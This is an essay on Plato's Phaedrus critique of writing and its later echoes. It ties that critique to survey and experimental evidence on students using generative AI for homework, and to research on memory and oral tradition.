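# Plato's worry that writing weakens memory, and what studies of students using AI for homework show

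## The worry about writing, and how learning is measured

In a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Plato raised the worry that people who can write things down will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being so. Critics have since raised much the same worry about printed books, pocket calculators and search engines. Teachers and parents now raise it about generative AI, software such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek that writes text, solves problems and answers questions on request. The worry combines several claims about memory, knowledge and skill, and psychologists and economists have tested some of them directly.

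Plato (about 428 to about 348 BC) was a follower of Socrates and wrote nearly all his philosophy as conversations, most of them led by Socrates. In the *Phaedrus*, which scholars usually date to around 370 BC, Socrates tells his companion Phaedrus a story about the invention of writing (274c to 275b in the standard page numbering; the English text is on Perseus, an online library of Greek and Latin works). The Egyptian god Theuth, who had invented letters as well as arithmetic, geometry and astronomy, took his inventions to Thamus, the king of all Egypt, and urged him to share them with the people. Theuth promised that letters would make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories, calling his discovery "an elixir of memory and wisdom". Thamus replied that the inventor of an art is not the one to judge its effect on its users, and that Theuth was too fond of letters to see that they would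 do the opposite of what he claimed. People who learned to write would grow forgetful, because they would trust marks outside themselves and stop exercising their memory. Theuth had found an elixir "not of memory, but of reminding". His pupils would read a great deal without instruction and seem to know many things, but they would be mostly ignorant and hard to get along with. Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up Egyptian stories, then says he thinks the king is right.

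### How many students use generative AI, and for what

People retell the story now because most students use generative AI for schoolwork, though estimates vary with who is polled and what counts as use. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates, in which 94 percent had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 89 percent a year earlier and just over half the year before that. The figure includes some mild uses, such as asking a chatbot to explain a concept (61 percent) or summarise an article (about half). Twelve percent had put AI-written text straight into work they handed in, up from 3 percent in 2024.

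Use is lower among American teenagers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 54 percent had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork that way. The following spring, Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that studies children and technology, surveyed 1,017 teenagers of the same ages and put the share at 70 percent (*Teens in the AI Era*, 2026). The difference can't be read purely as growth, because Pew asked about chatbots and Common Sense Media asked about any website or app that simulates human intelligence, which includes writing assistants such as Grammarly. The research organisation RAND has better evidence of growth because it asked its own youth panel the question at two dates. Schwartz and Diliberti (2026) report the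 results in *More Students Use AI for Homework*. According to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026), 48 percent of middle school, high school and college students used AI for homework in May 2025, and 62 percent did in December. Most of the rise came from middle and high school students.

Other rich countries look similar. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, asked about chatbots in the 2025 round of PISA, its tests of 15-year-olds. Its *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46 percent of students in member countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. About one in five use them almost daily for schoolwork, according to *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the same study.

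For the worry about learning, the kind of AI use matters more than the total. Common Sense Media asked teenagers who used AI what they did with it, and they could choose more than one use. About 63 percent got an answer from AI: 35 percent corrected or improved it from their own knowledge, 31 percent reworded it to sound like themselves, and 25 percent used it unchanged. That 25 percent is roughly one in six of all American teenagers. But 77 percent of users also went to AI for help short of an answer, such as ideas for starting or a check on finished work, so many teenagers do both.

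All of these figures depend on what students are willing to admit. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed American undergraduates for *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* and found that students report far more misuse by their peers than by themselves. They are either understating their own misuse or exaggerating their peers', and probably doing both.

AI tools can do most of the homework a teacher is likely to set. Common Sense Media's testers gave homework assignments to AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, and it completed every one. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) cites a 2024 test in which two much weaker Chinese models got around 90 percent of school homework, practice and mock-exam questions right. Teachers can therefore no longer infer much from good homework about what a student could do alone.

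Students themselves are uneasy about this. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon found that 92 percent of the students in their study thought AI harmful to writing, and in RAND's December survey 67 percent thought that using it for schoolwork harms critical thinking. Yet two thirds of the teenage users in Common Sense Media's survey agreed that AI helps them understand their schoolwork, not just finish it faster, while 39 percent felt they were missing out on learning. In September 2026, New York City imposed a one-year moratorium on student use of generative AI in its schools through eighth grade, which affects nearly 600,000 students, according to News 12's *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI* (2026).

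### Four questions inside the worry

Opinion polls cannot show whether Thamus was right, partly because he made several claims at once. A person can accept one and reject the rest, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

*Does the tool weaken memory?* This question is about the general ability to remember. If writing weakens it, people who have relied on writing for years will remember less of anything new, such as a poem or a list of errands, even when they have no paper to hand. To find out, a researcher has to test memory on new material and compare people who have relied on the tool with people who have not.

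*Does it leave reminders in place of knowledge?* A reminder is an external mark that brings something back to mind, while memory is held in the person. A woman who keeps every phone number in her phone may have an excellent memory and still not know her sister's number. We could test this by taking the phone away and asking her for the number. If she can't give it, that is evidence that she doesn't know that number, but it doesn't show whether her memory has got worse in general.

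*Does it make people think they know more than they do?* Theuth's pupils would seem wise, presumably to themselves as well as to others. To test for this kind of misjudgement, researchers ask people how well they expect to do on a test, then compare their predictions with their scores. A reader could learn a lot from a book and still overestimate how much she had learned.

*Does good assisted work build lasting skill?* Thamus hardly touches on this question, because a scroll could hold an answer that somebody had already worked out but could not work out a new one. A chatbot can write an essay on a topic the teacher made up that morning, so a student can now hand in new and competent work without practising any of the steps that went into it. Whether she could produce something like it on her own next month is a separate question from whether the work is good.

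### Performance and learning

That last question depends on the difference between performance and learning. *Performance* is how well someone does a task at the time, with whatever help is available. *Learning* is a lasting change in what a person can do later without the help. Suppose a student solves ten quadratic equations at home with a chatbot open and gets all ten right. Her performance is perfect, but neither she nor anyone else knows yet whether she has learned anything. She may have asked for a hint on the first equation and done the other nine by the same method, or she may have photographed the page and copied the chatbot's answers.

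To tell these cases apart, somebody has to give her an *unassisted test*, one that students take without the tool they had during practice. An ordinary closed-book exam will do if it covers the same material with new questions. Such tests can show a large gap between performance and learning. In the Chinese secondary schools that Strömberg and colleagues studied, homework scores rose after students took up AI, while their closed-book exam scores fell.

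The word "lasting" adds a requirement that is easy to skip. A test ten minutes after practice picks up things the student will have forgotten by the weekend, so a test after a week or a term is better evidence of learning. Later tests are also harder to run, since students change classes or don't turn up, which may be one reason why good long-run evidence is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, draws on a review that found more than 800 papers on AI in education, of which only 20 were high-quality studies of cause and effect on students or teachers. Most of the research looked at short-term performance on a task, and none of the 20 tested a student-facing tool in an American school.

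### Why chance should decide who gets the tool

An unassisted test measures what students can do, but it can't by itself show how using AI affected them. In the PISA results, students who use AI for particular school tasks, such as summarising texts or drafting, score about 20 points lower in science than students who don't, a gap that the OECD equates with about a year of schooling. AI use may have lowered their scores, but students who find science hard also have more reason to ask a chatbot for help, which could produce the gap even if the chatbot did them no harm. Both explanations may be partly true. The result also depends on which kind of use students are asked about, because those who use AI weekly for the more general purpose of helping them learn score about the same as non-users.

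A *randomized trial* is an experiment in which chance decides who gets the tool, so that the groups are otherwise alike on average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of 200 students practises with a chatbot or with only a textbook. A week later, all of them sit the same test without either. Because the toss doesn't depend on earlier marks, motivation or home life, the two groups should be similar in all three. If the chatbot group then scores clearly lower, the chatbot is the most likely reason.

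Trials have a weakness too, because students in them typically use the version of the tool that researchers give them, in sessions that researchers schedule. A teenager alone with a phone at eleven at night may use a chatbot quite differently. So a trial can give a trustworthy answer about a situation that few students are ever in. Studies that follow ordinary students over months or years capture more typical use, but the users and non-users may not have been comparable to begin with. The evidence is much more convincing when both kinds of study point the same way.

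### Reading an effect in standard deviations

Researchers who compare results from different tests need a common unit, because three marks on one exam may be worth far more than three marks on another. They usually use the *standard deviation* (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. They compute it by squaring each student's distance from the average, averaging the squares, and taking the square root. If four students score 45, 45, 75 and 75, the average is 60, everyone is 15 marks away from it, and the SD is 15. In a real class the distances vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of students fall within one SD of the average, which would be between 45 and 75 for a class with the same average and SD.

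Suppose that the students who practised without AI average 60 on the unassisted test, with an SD of 15, and the students who practised with it average 57. The AI group did 3 marks worse, which is 0.2 SD (3 divided by 15). If scores follow a bell curve, a middling student from the AI group would rank about 58th among 100 students from the other group, instead of about 50th. Most parents would not notice such a drop in one child, but a school system would notice it if it happened to every student.

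The size of an effect in SDs also depends on how widely scores are spread. The same 3 marks would be 0.5 SD on a test where scores bunch more tightly, with an SD of 6, which sounds much worse. Strömberg and colleagues point this out about their own figures. The drop they report in monthly exam scores is 1.4 SD when they average each student's marks across subjects, but about half that when measured against the wider spread of marks within a single subject. Percentages don't depend on the spread, but they do depend on the average. Losing 3 marks is a 5 percent drop when the average is 60, but a 10 percent drop on a harder paper where the average is 30, so it is worth looking for both measures.

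Sample size also matters. With 30 students in each group and an SD of 15, chance alone will often produce a gap of 3 or 4 marks between two groups that were treated identically, so a difference of 0.2 SD (3 marks) in a trial that small is hardly evidence of an effect. With 1,000 students in each group, the gap from chance is typically under one mark, and a 3-mark difference is very hard to attribute to chance.

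## What the Phaedrus argues, claim by claim

Thamus had no experiment to appeal to, only an argument, and he gets through it in a few sentences. The part about memory needs a step that he leaves unsaid, which is line 3 here:

1. People who learn to write will trust marks outside themselves.
2. People who trust outside marks will not practise their memory.
3. Memory gets worse when people do not practise it.
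4. So writing will make those who learn it forgetful.

Without line 3, people could give up practising and lose nothing.

Every line is a factual claim, so evidence could count against it. Hardly anyone would dispute that people trust what they write down. A merchant who records a debt doesn't usually learn it by heart as well. It is more doubtful that people then practise their memory less, because they can also practise from a written text. The *Phaedrus* opens with an example. Phaedrus has spent the morning with Lysias, who wrote court speeches for other people to deliver, and Socrates asks him to repeat what he heard. Phaedrus pleads his "unpractised memory", in Benjamin Jowett's translation on the Internet Classics Archive. Socrates suspects that he has pored over the manuscript until he knew it, as Arieti recounts in *Interpreting Plato*, and then spots the scroll under his cloak. So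 Phaedrus was exercising his memory because he had a scroll, which is the opposite of what Thamus predicts.

Whether less practice weakens memory in general depends on how memory works. If it is like a muscle, someone who stops memorising speeches will also get worse at remembering faces and errands. If it is more like a set of separate skills, he will get worse at memorising speeches, but perhaps at nothing else. Thamus doesn't say which he believes, but he predicts forgetfulness in general, so his argument seems to depend on memory being like a muscle.

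Evidence can't settle everything between Thamus and Theuth, though. Thamus assumes that forgetfulness is a serious loss and never weighs it against what the Egyptians would gain from writing. Theuth gets only one sentence, which promotes his invention. Staehler's *Theuth Versus Thamus* suggests he may have had in mind that people could record and share facts, stories and discoveries, and that a record helps systematic thought. Someone could accept all four of Thamus's claims and still think the Egyptians should adopt writing.

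### Memory, recollection and reminders

Plato also uses "memory" in a sense that most modern retellings leave out. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates describes souls that once saw the *Forms*, the perfect originals that beautiful things and just acts imperfectly copy. On this view, learning about beauty or justice means *recollecting* something the soul already holds. Charles Griswold, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry*, thinks this matters a great deal to the complaint about writing, because writing gets in the way of the questions and answers that draw such knowledge out. A university reading guide, CriticaLink's *Plato*, interprets Thamus in the same way.

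Nobody can test whether souls once saw the Forms, but the theory of recollection also contains a more ordinary claim that can be tested. It holds that people come to understand something by working it out under questioning, not by taking in somebody else's conclusion. This is closer to teachers' worries about homework than the idea that memory weakens without exercise, as a muscle does. The everyday meaning of memory still matters, though, because Thamus talks about *practising* memory, which fits reciting a poem at least as well as contemplating Beauty.

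Theuth and Thamus both call writing a *pharmakon*, the Greek word for a drug, which may be a medicine or a poison. Harold North Fowler translates it as "elixir" in Plato's *Phaedrus* (1914), while Reginald Hackforth's 1952 version, which appears in *Plato on Writing*, has "recipe". The two speakers agree about what writing is but disagree about its effect on the user's mind, a dispute that rests on the distinction between *mneme* (memory) and *hypomnesis* (reminding).

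Socrates then goes further than the king. In the translation on Perseus, he says that only an "utterly simple person" would think written words do anything except remind someone who already knows the subject. Taken literally, this is false, because a sailor can learn where harbours are by reading a list of them. The claim is much more plausible about justice and goodness, the things Socrates cares most about, because a person can memorize a definition of justice without being able to apply it to the next hard case. We could call this a claim about understanding rather than information, although Plato doesn't draw that distinction himself.

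In *Alcidamas, Isocrates, and Plato on speech, writing, and philosophical rhetoric*, McCoy brings out another difficulty. If all learning of the important things is recollection, then good conversation also only reminds people, so writing can't be defective merely because it reminds. The problem must arise when the written words refer to something the reader never worked out and so has nothing to recall.

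### Seeming wise

Thamus blames false wisdom on reading "without instruction", so part of his complaint is that the pupils lack a teacher. Translators differ on whether the pupils fool other people or themselves. In Fowler's English they "only appear wise", which could mean that other people overrate them. In Hackforth's they are filled with "the conceit of wisdom", and in the version Staehler uses they imagine that they know a great deal. The Greek verb can mean either "seem" or "think", and Plato probably meant both. The two claims need separate tests, since someone who seems wise to others may know how little he knows.

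Staehler points out that a careless student can pick up hearsay just as easily without reading. If so, the problem is unexamined learning, and writing is only one source of it. That seems right, but writing could still make the problem worse, because a library gives a student far more to learn superficially than gossip does, and the student can read it with no one else present.

### The silent text and the living word

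Unlike the king's objections to writing, Socrates' own concern texts more than readers (275d to 275e). He compares written words to paintings, which look alive but stay silent when questioned. A text, he says, only repeats the same words. It reaches both people who understand it and people who have no business with it, and cannot tell which of them to address. In his account, when a reader misunderstands or abuses a text, it needs its "father", the author, to defend it.

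These claims are plainly true of a scroll, but whether they make scrolls bad for learning is disputable. A scroll can't help a reader who gets stuck or correct one who misreads it, while a teacher would notice the confusion and try another explanation. But the sameness that bothers Socrates is also useful, because two people who disagree about what an author meant can go back and check the text. Hatab (2007), in *Writing Knowledge in the Soul*, argues that philosophy depended on fixed texts because they let readers scan for inconsistencies and see how a whole argument fits together, which is hard to do with speech.

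The complaint in the *Phaedrus* that writing cannot answer questions is the one that applies least to generative AI. A chatbot answers questions, and it will explain the same step five ways to somebody who asks five times. But Socrates also wanted conversation to leave the learner able to give the answers.

Socrates contrasts writing with a better kind of speech, the word "written with intelligence in the mind of the learner" (276a), which can defend itself and knows when to keep quiet. At a summer festival, Athenian women planted seeds in shallow pots called "gardens of Adonis". The plants shot up in about eight days with hardly any root, and the women threw them into the sea when the festival ended. A sensible farmer might plant such a garden for fun, but he would sow the seed he cared about in proper ground and wait until the eighth month. In the same way, a man with knowledge of justice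 and goodness will choose a suitable soul and plant his words there by *dialectic*, Plato's name for philosophical question and answer. Those words will yield seed from which others grow in other minds (276e to 277a). By this demanding standard, students have learned something only if they can still answer objections long afterwards and can teach it to someone else.

Socrates still gives writing a modest place. The same man will plant his "gardens of letters" for amusement and to store up reminders for himself against the forgetfulness of old age, and for others who follow the same path (276d). Socrates calls this much better than spending one's evenings at banquets. His closing remarks make it clearer still that he doesn't object to writing itself, because he is just as hard on the spoken performances of *rhapsodes*, the professional reciters of Homer, who try to sway an audience and give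 it no chance to ask questions (277e, also on Perseus).

### Alcidamas and Isocrates

Other Athenian teachers argued about writing before Plato did, or at about the same time. Alcidamas, who taught public speaking, attacked speechwriters in a short work, *On Those Who Write Written Speeches*, which one scholar dates to about 390 BC. McCoy thinks Plato probably wrote later, since he combines images that Alcidamas and another writer use separately, but warns that nobody can date any of these works exactly.

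Alcidamas objects to writing on practical grounds. He says it deserves less admiration than speaking because it is easier, since a writer can take his time, borrow phrases and revise. A speaker has to perform when the water clock is running in court or when the herald asks who wishes to address the Assembly. He also thinks the habit of writing makes people worse at speaking. People used to composing slowly can't speak freely, he says, just as men who have worn chains for a long time can't walk normally after their release. Like Socrates, he calls a written speech an image of the real thing, as a statue is of a body, and he considers it handsome but useless.

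McCoy counts the harm to memory as common ground between Alcidamas and Plato, but the two connect writing with forgetting for nearly opposite reasons. Thamus expects people who write to use their memory too little. Alcidamas complains that delivering a written speech demands too much of it, because the speaker must memorise the text word for word and falls silent if he loses a phrase. A man speaking off the cuff needs to remember only a few main points and can go back to one he forgot.

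Alcidamas also came close to the idea of the unassisted test. He thought it terrible that a man who promises to educate others could show his wisdom only with his writing tablet or book at hand, and do no better than the uneducated without them. He draws the distinction between performance and learning in a fourth-century courtroom setting, and more sharply than Thamus does.

He put his attack on writing in writing, and he knew this looked odd. He justified it by saying he wanted to show how easily an orator could write better than the writers. He added that a text lets people who never heard him judge his talent and leaves a memorial after his death.

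Isocrates, a famous teacher who wrote speeches for a living, did not think the choice between speaking and writing was the important one. In *Against the Sophists* he criticizes rival teachers who promise too much and teach eloquence as though it were the alphabet. He says the use of a letter never changes, while the right words depend on the speaker and the occasion, so a student needs talent, practice and a good model to imitate, which fixed rules cannot replace. A speech can meet or fail this standard whether it is written or spoken. At the end of the *Phaedrus* Socrates predicts great things for the young Isocrates and says there is some philosophy in his mind, though some scholars have read the whole dialogue as an attack on him.

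### Why Plato wrote it down

Plato put this criticism of writing into one of the most carefully written works in Greek. Some media theorists treat the story as the founding myth of their field, and Sutherland (2022) observes in *Plato's Prescription* that the story, as a written text, can't meet its own standard of truth. Scholars have three main ways of dealing with this problem, and a French philosopher has a fourth.

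Some think that Socrates speaks for Plato and that Plato meant what Socrates says. The Tübingen School, a group of German scholars that began with Hans Joachim Krämer and Konrad Gaiser, holds that Plato kept his most important teaching for conversation. They look for traces of it in Aristotle and in ancient reports of a lecture on the Good. Staehler objects that this abandons the dialogues for a few short, unhelpful remarks by other people. The view also resembles the liar's paradox, because it takes one dialogue at face value as the reason not to take the dialogues at face value. Leo Strauss, a political philosopher who wrote a good deal on Plato, warned against assuming that any character states the author's view, which nobody would assume about Shakespeare.

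Strauss, like the German translator Friedrich Schleiermacher before him, thinks the dialogue form escapes the charge. He says that a Platonic dialogue, properly read, has "the flexibility or adaptability of oral communication". It gives one reader a story to start from and another an argument, and leaves a lot for both to finish. The introduction to a modern translation, *Plato Phaedrus*, raises a similar possibility. The objection is that if a reader thinks of a question that Phaedrus didn't ask, Socrates will not answer it. Drew Hyland, whom Staehler quotes, makes the more modest claim that Plato thought the dialogue form made writing a risk worth taking. Hatab suggests that the dialogues may have been teaching material for the Academy, Plato's school, where people read them aloud and argued over them. If so, Plato was usually nearby to defend what he had written.

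Others think Plato had a narrower target. Seth Benardete, who followed Strauss, argues that the real subject is publication, above all written laws. In support of this, the discussion begins with politicians who are ashamed to leave speeches behind (257d), and Socrates mentions lawgivers and sends his final message to Lysias the speechwriter and Solon the legislator. But he also sends it to Homer, and Theuth invents letters rather than legislation. Staehler finds Benardete unconvincing for much the same reason.

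The evidence is against reading Plato as wanting people to give up writing. Before the myth, Socrates says that only writing badly is shameful, not writing itself (258d), and Hatab notes that Plato's *Laws* makes reading and writing a required part of education. Plato's position is probably that a text alone can never give someone knowledge, and that a writer who thinks it can should be embarrassed. Which reading is right hardly matters for judging the factual claims. Socrates makes the same point when Phaedrus teases him about Egyptian stories, telling him to ask whether the words are true, not who said them or what country the speaker came from.

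Jacques Derrida's essay "Plato's Pharmacy" (1968) starts from the word *pharmakon*. He argues that translating it as "remedy" settles whether writing is a remedy or a poison, which the Greek leaves open. Socrates wants to keep living speech inside the soul and dead writing outside it, yet he describes the best speech as a word *written* in the soul. Derrida concludes that the boundary was never secure, because living memory also depends on traces that can come back without their original source. This is a good objection to Plato's picture of pure inner knowledge, but it does less harm to the ordinary contrast between memory and reminder. A poem learned by heart may well be a sort of inscription, but the person who learned it can still recite it after losing the scroll.

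### The Seventh Letter

The best evidence for the Tübingen view comes from the Seventh Letter, which is not one of the dialogues and may not be by Plato. It purports to date from 354 BC and addresses the friends of Dion, a Sicilian politician close to Plato who had recently died. The writer describes visiting Dionysius II, the ruler of Syracuse, and testing him by explaining how much work philosophy takes and watching whether he got down to it or gave up. Dionysius failed because he claimed to know the main points already from what he had picked up from other teachers, and he later wrote a book about them. The writer compares such people to men with sunburn, coloured only on the surface. Dionysius resembles Theuth's pupils, except that he got his secondhand knowledge largely by listening.

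The writer adds that "there does not exist, nor will there ever exist" any treatise of his on the subjects he takes most seriously (341c, in the text on Perseids, an online collection of ancient texts). He says understanding comes suddenly, after long work and life with the subject, like a light from a leaping spark. His example is a circle, which is different from its name, its definition, the figure that someone draws and rubs out, and the knowledge of it in a person's soul. Words and drawings are unreliable guides to the circle itself, so no sensible person will put his thoughts into language, least of all in a written form that he can't alter (Plato's *Epistles* (1929), 343a). Knowledge comes only from comparing names, definitions and figures under friendly questioning.

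One passage in the letter fits the *Phaedrus* badly. The writer says that Dionysius can't have meant his book as an aid to memory, since nobody who has grasped these truths is in danger of forgetting them (344d to 344e). But in the *Phaedrus*, a man who knows about justice and goodness writes to help himself remember when he is old. With some effort, the two could be reconciled, perhaps by confining the letter's claim to a few highest truths.

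Scholars have disputed for centuries whether Plato wrote the Seventh Letter (Trapp 2016, *Against the Authenticity of the Seventh Letter*). Charles Kahn, reviewing the latest case against it in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (*The Pseudo-Platonic Seventh Letter*), recalls that none of his teachers in the 1950s doubted it. Doubt returned later in the century, and in 2015 Oxford published a book in which Myles Burnyeat and Michael Frede reject the letter's authenticity. Burnyeat thinks the letter's argument about language is too incompetent to be Plato's. Kahn finds no such argument there, only a loose sketch of how little contact people have with reality, and he can't believe that a forger would have invented Plato's early sympathy with the oligarchs who ruled Athens. Nicholas Denyer, in *The Seventh Letter*, sides with Burnyeat and Frede. James Romm, quoted in *The Seventh Platonic Letter*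 (2023), thinks confidence in Plato's letters as a whole may be recovering from a recent low. Even Burnyeat accepts that the remarks on the limits of writing are Platonic in spirit, so the letter adds less than one might expect, whether or not Plato wrote it.

The Second Letter, which is also of disputed authorship, goes further. Its writer advises Dionysius to avoid writing and learn things by heart, and then, in the translation on Perseus, tells him to read the letter repeatedly and burn it. Thamus's objection that writing weakens memory would hardly apply to a text used this way.

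### What each claim predicts

| Claim | What one would expect to observe if it were true |
|---|---|
| Writing weakens memory in general | People who have long relied on writing remember less new material than comparable people who have not, when neither group can take notes |
| People who trust outside marks practise less | People who expect to have a note later make less effort to remember, and recall less if the note goes missing |
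| Marks remind but do not teach | Readers who did not already know the subject do well with the text in front of them and badly without it |
| Reading without instruction makes people think they are wise | Readers expect higher scores than they get, and the gap shrinks when a teacher questions them |
| A text cannot answer | Learners who can ask questions understand more than learners who have the same material only on the page |
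| A text cannot choose its readers | The same text helps prepared readers and confuses or misleads unprepared ones |
| Words sown by question and answer last | Months later, students taught this way can meet new objections and explain the subject to someone else |
| Habitual writing makes speech less fluent (Alcidamas) | People who train by writing speak worse without preparation than people who spent the same time speaking |

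## Memory as a capacity and memory as a practised skill: writing and print

Thamus's argument depends on memory working like a muscle, but "a good memory" can mean two things. *Memory capacity* is a person's ability to take in and keep new material of any kind. A *practised memory skill* is a trained ability to remember one kind of material, such as speeches, chess positions or the streets of London.

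In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon showed that practice can greatly improve a memory skill without increasing general memory capacity. They trained a student, whom they called SF, to repeat random digits after hearing them once. He started at an ordinary seven digits, and after more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79. SF was a keen runner and had learned to hear groups of digits as race times, such as 3492 as a mile in 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. When the researchers switched from digits to consonants, he could repeat only about six.

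William James had tried a similar experiment on himself for his *Principles of Psychology* (1890). He learned 158 lines of a Victor Hugo poem in about 132 minutes, then spent about twenty minutes a day for 38 days memorising the first book of *Paradise Lost*. When he went back to Hugo, another 158 lines took him about 152 minutes. James blamed tiredness, and one man's result proves little, but the practice doesn't seem to have strengthened his memory. Both experiments measured what people gain from practice, while Thamus worried about what they lose without it. Still, if years of learning speeches would not make an Athenian better at remembering errands, giving up speeches probably wouldn't make him worse at it.

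### What the old critics were complaining about

Many scholars have sided with Thamus. One, quoted by the blog Laudator Temporis Acti in *literacy saps memory* (2025), calls it a truism that literacy saps memory, and thinks verbal memory is far more developed in societies without writing because people there need it and practise it constantly. Supporters of this view can cite critics from antiquity to the printing press, though most of those critics, read in context, had a narrower complaint.

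Quintilian, who taught public speaking in Rome in the first century AD, comes closest to commenting directly on the *Phaedrus*. In the eleventh book of the *Institutio Oratoria* (H. E. Butler's translation, 1920), after saying that training lets people do things they could not do before, he reports Plato's view that writing hinders memory. He takes the reason to be that once we have written something down, we stop guarding it and lose it "out of sheer carelessness". This explanation concerns memory for what was written down, not the writer's memory in general. Quintilian did not object to written aids, and later in the same chapter he tells students to learn a speech from the tablets on which they wrote it, because picturing the page will help them find their place.

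*Mnemotechnics and the Reception of the Aeneid in Late Antiquity* (Ziolkowski, 1999) quotes a passage in which Quintilian also tells would-be orators who have neither a strong memory nor a gift for improvising to give up pleading and take to writing. If many Romans followed that advice, writers would have had worse memories than orators even if writing did not weaken memory.

The druids, the priests of Gaul, seem to have shared Thamus's worry about writing. In the sixth book of his *Gallic War*, Julius Caesar writes that their pupils reportedly learn a great number of verses by heart, and that some therefore stay in training for twenty years. The druids thought it wrong to write these verses down, although they used Greek letters for most other business. Caesar guesses at two reasons. They wanted to keep their teaching from the public, and they didn't want pupils to rely on writing and neglect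 their memories, as he thinks most people do.

This is Caesar's theory, and no druid's own account survives to check it against. Krebs, in *'Greetings, Cicero!'*, compares the passage with Plato, and if Caesar got the idea from the *Phaedrus*, the druids add no independent support for it. According to *The Suppression of the Druids in Caesar's Gallic War*, Caesar also kept the druids out of nearly all the rest of the book to make the Gauls look less sophisticated and less threatening. Even taken at face value, the passage is about how hard pupils work at learning certain verses, not how well they remember anything else.

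Diogenes Laertius tells a joke about Antisthenes, another follower of Socrates, in the *Vitae philosophorum*, the lives of the philosophers he compiled some six centuries later. When a friend complained that he had lost his notes, Antisthenes told him he should have written them on his mind instead of on paper. "Mind" is R. D. Hicks's 1925 translation of the Greek *psyche*. Sententiae Antiquae's *From Diogenes of Laertius on Antisthenes the Cynic* (2017) has "soul", which is closer to Plato's image of a word written in the learner. Antisthenes was suspicious of book learning generally, and Diogenes Laertius reports his advice that people who had reached discretion had better not study literature, in case outside influences led them astray. But he also wrote a great deal, so he can't have thought writing very dangerous. The friend's problem was that he didn't know what was in his notes. Diogenes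 Laertius also tells of Cleanthes, who was too poor to buy paper and wrote down the lectures of Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, on oyster shells and the shoulder blades of oxen. Cleanthes went on to succeed Zeno as head of the school.

The best-known early complaint about print, that "abundance of books makes men less studious", comes from Hieronimo Squarciafico, who edited classical texts for Venetian printers. Walter Ong, a historian of communication, dates it to 1477 in *Orality and Literacy* (1982) and links it to the fear that books destroy memory. But in 1477 Squarciafico was writing enthusiastically about the books he was helping to print. His doubts appear in a 1481 letter that, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing*, he wrote as if from the scholar Francesco Filelfo, who had just died. In it, the ghosts of great authors argue about printing in the Elysian Fields.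 Some praise it, some complain that unlettered men have taken it over and corrupted almost everything, and others fear for works that nobody prints. Squarciafico may have agreed with the critics, but he presented both sides, so it isn't safe to quote either as his own opinion.

Other Italian critics of the time had different worries. Filippo de Strata, a Dominican friar, called the press a whore and asked the Doge of Venice to ban it. He objected to errors, indecent poetry and cheap Bibles that let ignorant people interpret scripture for themselves, and he complained that people who could barely speak Italian would now feel qualified to teach Latin. This matches Thamus's charge of false wisdom but not his charge about memory. The humanist Niccolò Perotti thought some printed classics so inaccurate that it would have been better not to print them. These complaints were reasonable, since many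 early editions were bad and sometimes drove out better ones.

Some of the complaints circulating today are fakes. In one popular set, a teachers' conference complains in 1703 that students depend on slates, a principal complains in 1815 that they depend on paper, and similar complaints continue through pens to 1950. LaCapria (2019), in *Students Today Depend on Paper Too Much*, investigated the 1815 quotation after it spread on Facebook. Clay (2012), in *What do you mean, someone made them up*, traces the whole set to a 1978 issue of *The MATYC Journal*, a magazine for mathematics teachers at two-year colleges. Nobody has found an earlier source, and the journal's editor reportedly said in 2012 that he had written the quotations as satire.

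### Singers who believed they never changed a word

The idea that people remembered far more before writing rests largely on the assumption that singers knew long oral poems by heart. The *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* run to about 27,000 lines between them, but in the 1920s the American classicist Milman Parry worked out how a singer could produce such poems without memorising them. Homer's lines consist largely of *formulas*, ready-made phrases that fit the metre. For example, the poet introduces Odysseus's speech 72 times with a phrase meaning "there spoke up clever Odysseus". A singer who knows the story and has a large stock of these phrases can compose metrically correct lines as he goes.

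Parry couldn't test this on Homer, so he went to Yugoslavia, where he and his assistant Albert Lord recorded singers who mostly could not read but still performed long epics. The singers were sure they repeated songs exactly. One, Demail Zogić, told Parry that he could sing a song "word for word, and line for line" as he had learned it, and would sing it the same way in twenty years. Lord compared recordings and found that the story stayed recognisable, but no singer ever sang it twice in the same words. Lord thought "word for word" was only an emphatic way of saying "like". This seems right, because a man who has never seen a text has little reason to think of words as separate units that he could count and check.

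Their memories were still impressive. A singer could perform a long song after hearing it once, although he often wanted a day to absorb it first. Ong points out that waiting a day generally makes a memorised text harder to recite, so these singers were not reciting word for word from memory.

The same gap between belief and performance appears in Africa. Among the LoDagaa of northern Ghana, the anthropologist Jack Goody recorded a religious invocation, only about a dozen lines long, that everyone "knows". A listener will correct someone who gets it wrong, yet the wording changes between recitations, even by the same person. Jeff Opland found that when poets in South Africa made a serious effort to repeat a poem exactly, their versions matched by at least 60 percent. In *Memory in Oral Tradition*, Goody (2012) also warns against confusing societies that have no writing with the spoken traditions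 of literate ones. He thinks Parry's work does this, since Yugoslavia was full of books even if most of the singers couldn't read them.

### Whether long exact recall needs a text

The psychologist Ian Hunter made the strongest version of the argument in "Lengthy Verbatim Recall" (1985). He argued that the ability to recall fifty or more words exactly develops as an adaptation to written text and doesn't arise where text is unknown. To learn a long passage exactly, a person has to return to it many times and check his version against it. A spoken performance is gone once it is over, and the next will differ, so neither teacher nor pupil can detect changes in the wording. Hunter called the belief that people without writing had this ability "the mistaken projection by literates of text-dependent frames of reference".

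If Hunter is right, Thamus had it nearly backwards, because writing made it possible to memorise long passages exactly. A short piece in First Things, *Memory and Writing*, draws that conclusion from Goody's similar findings and says Plato should not have worried.

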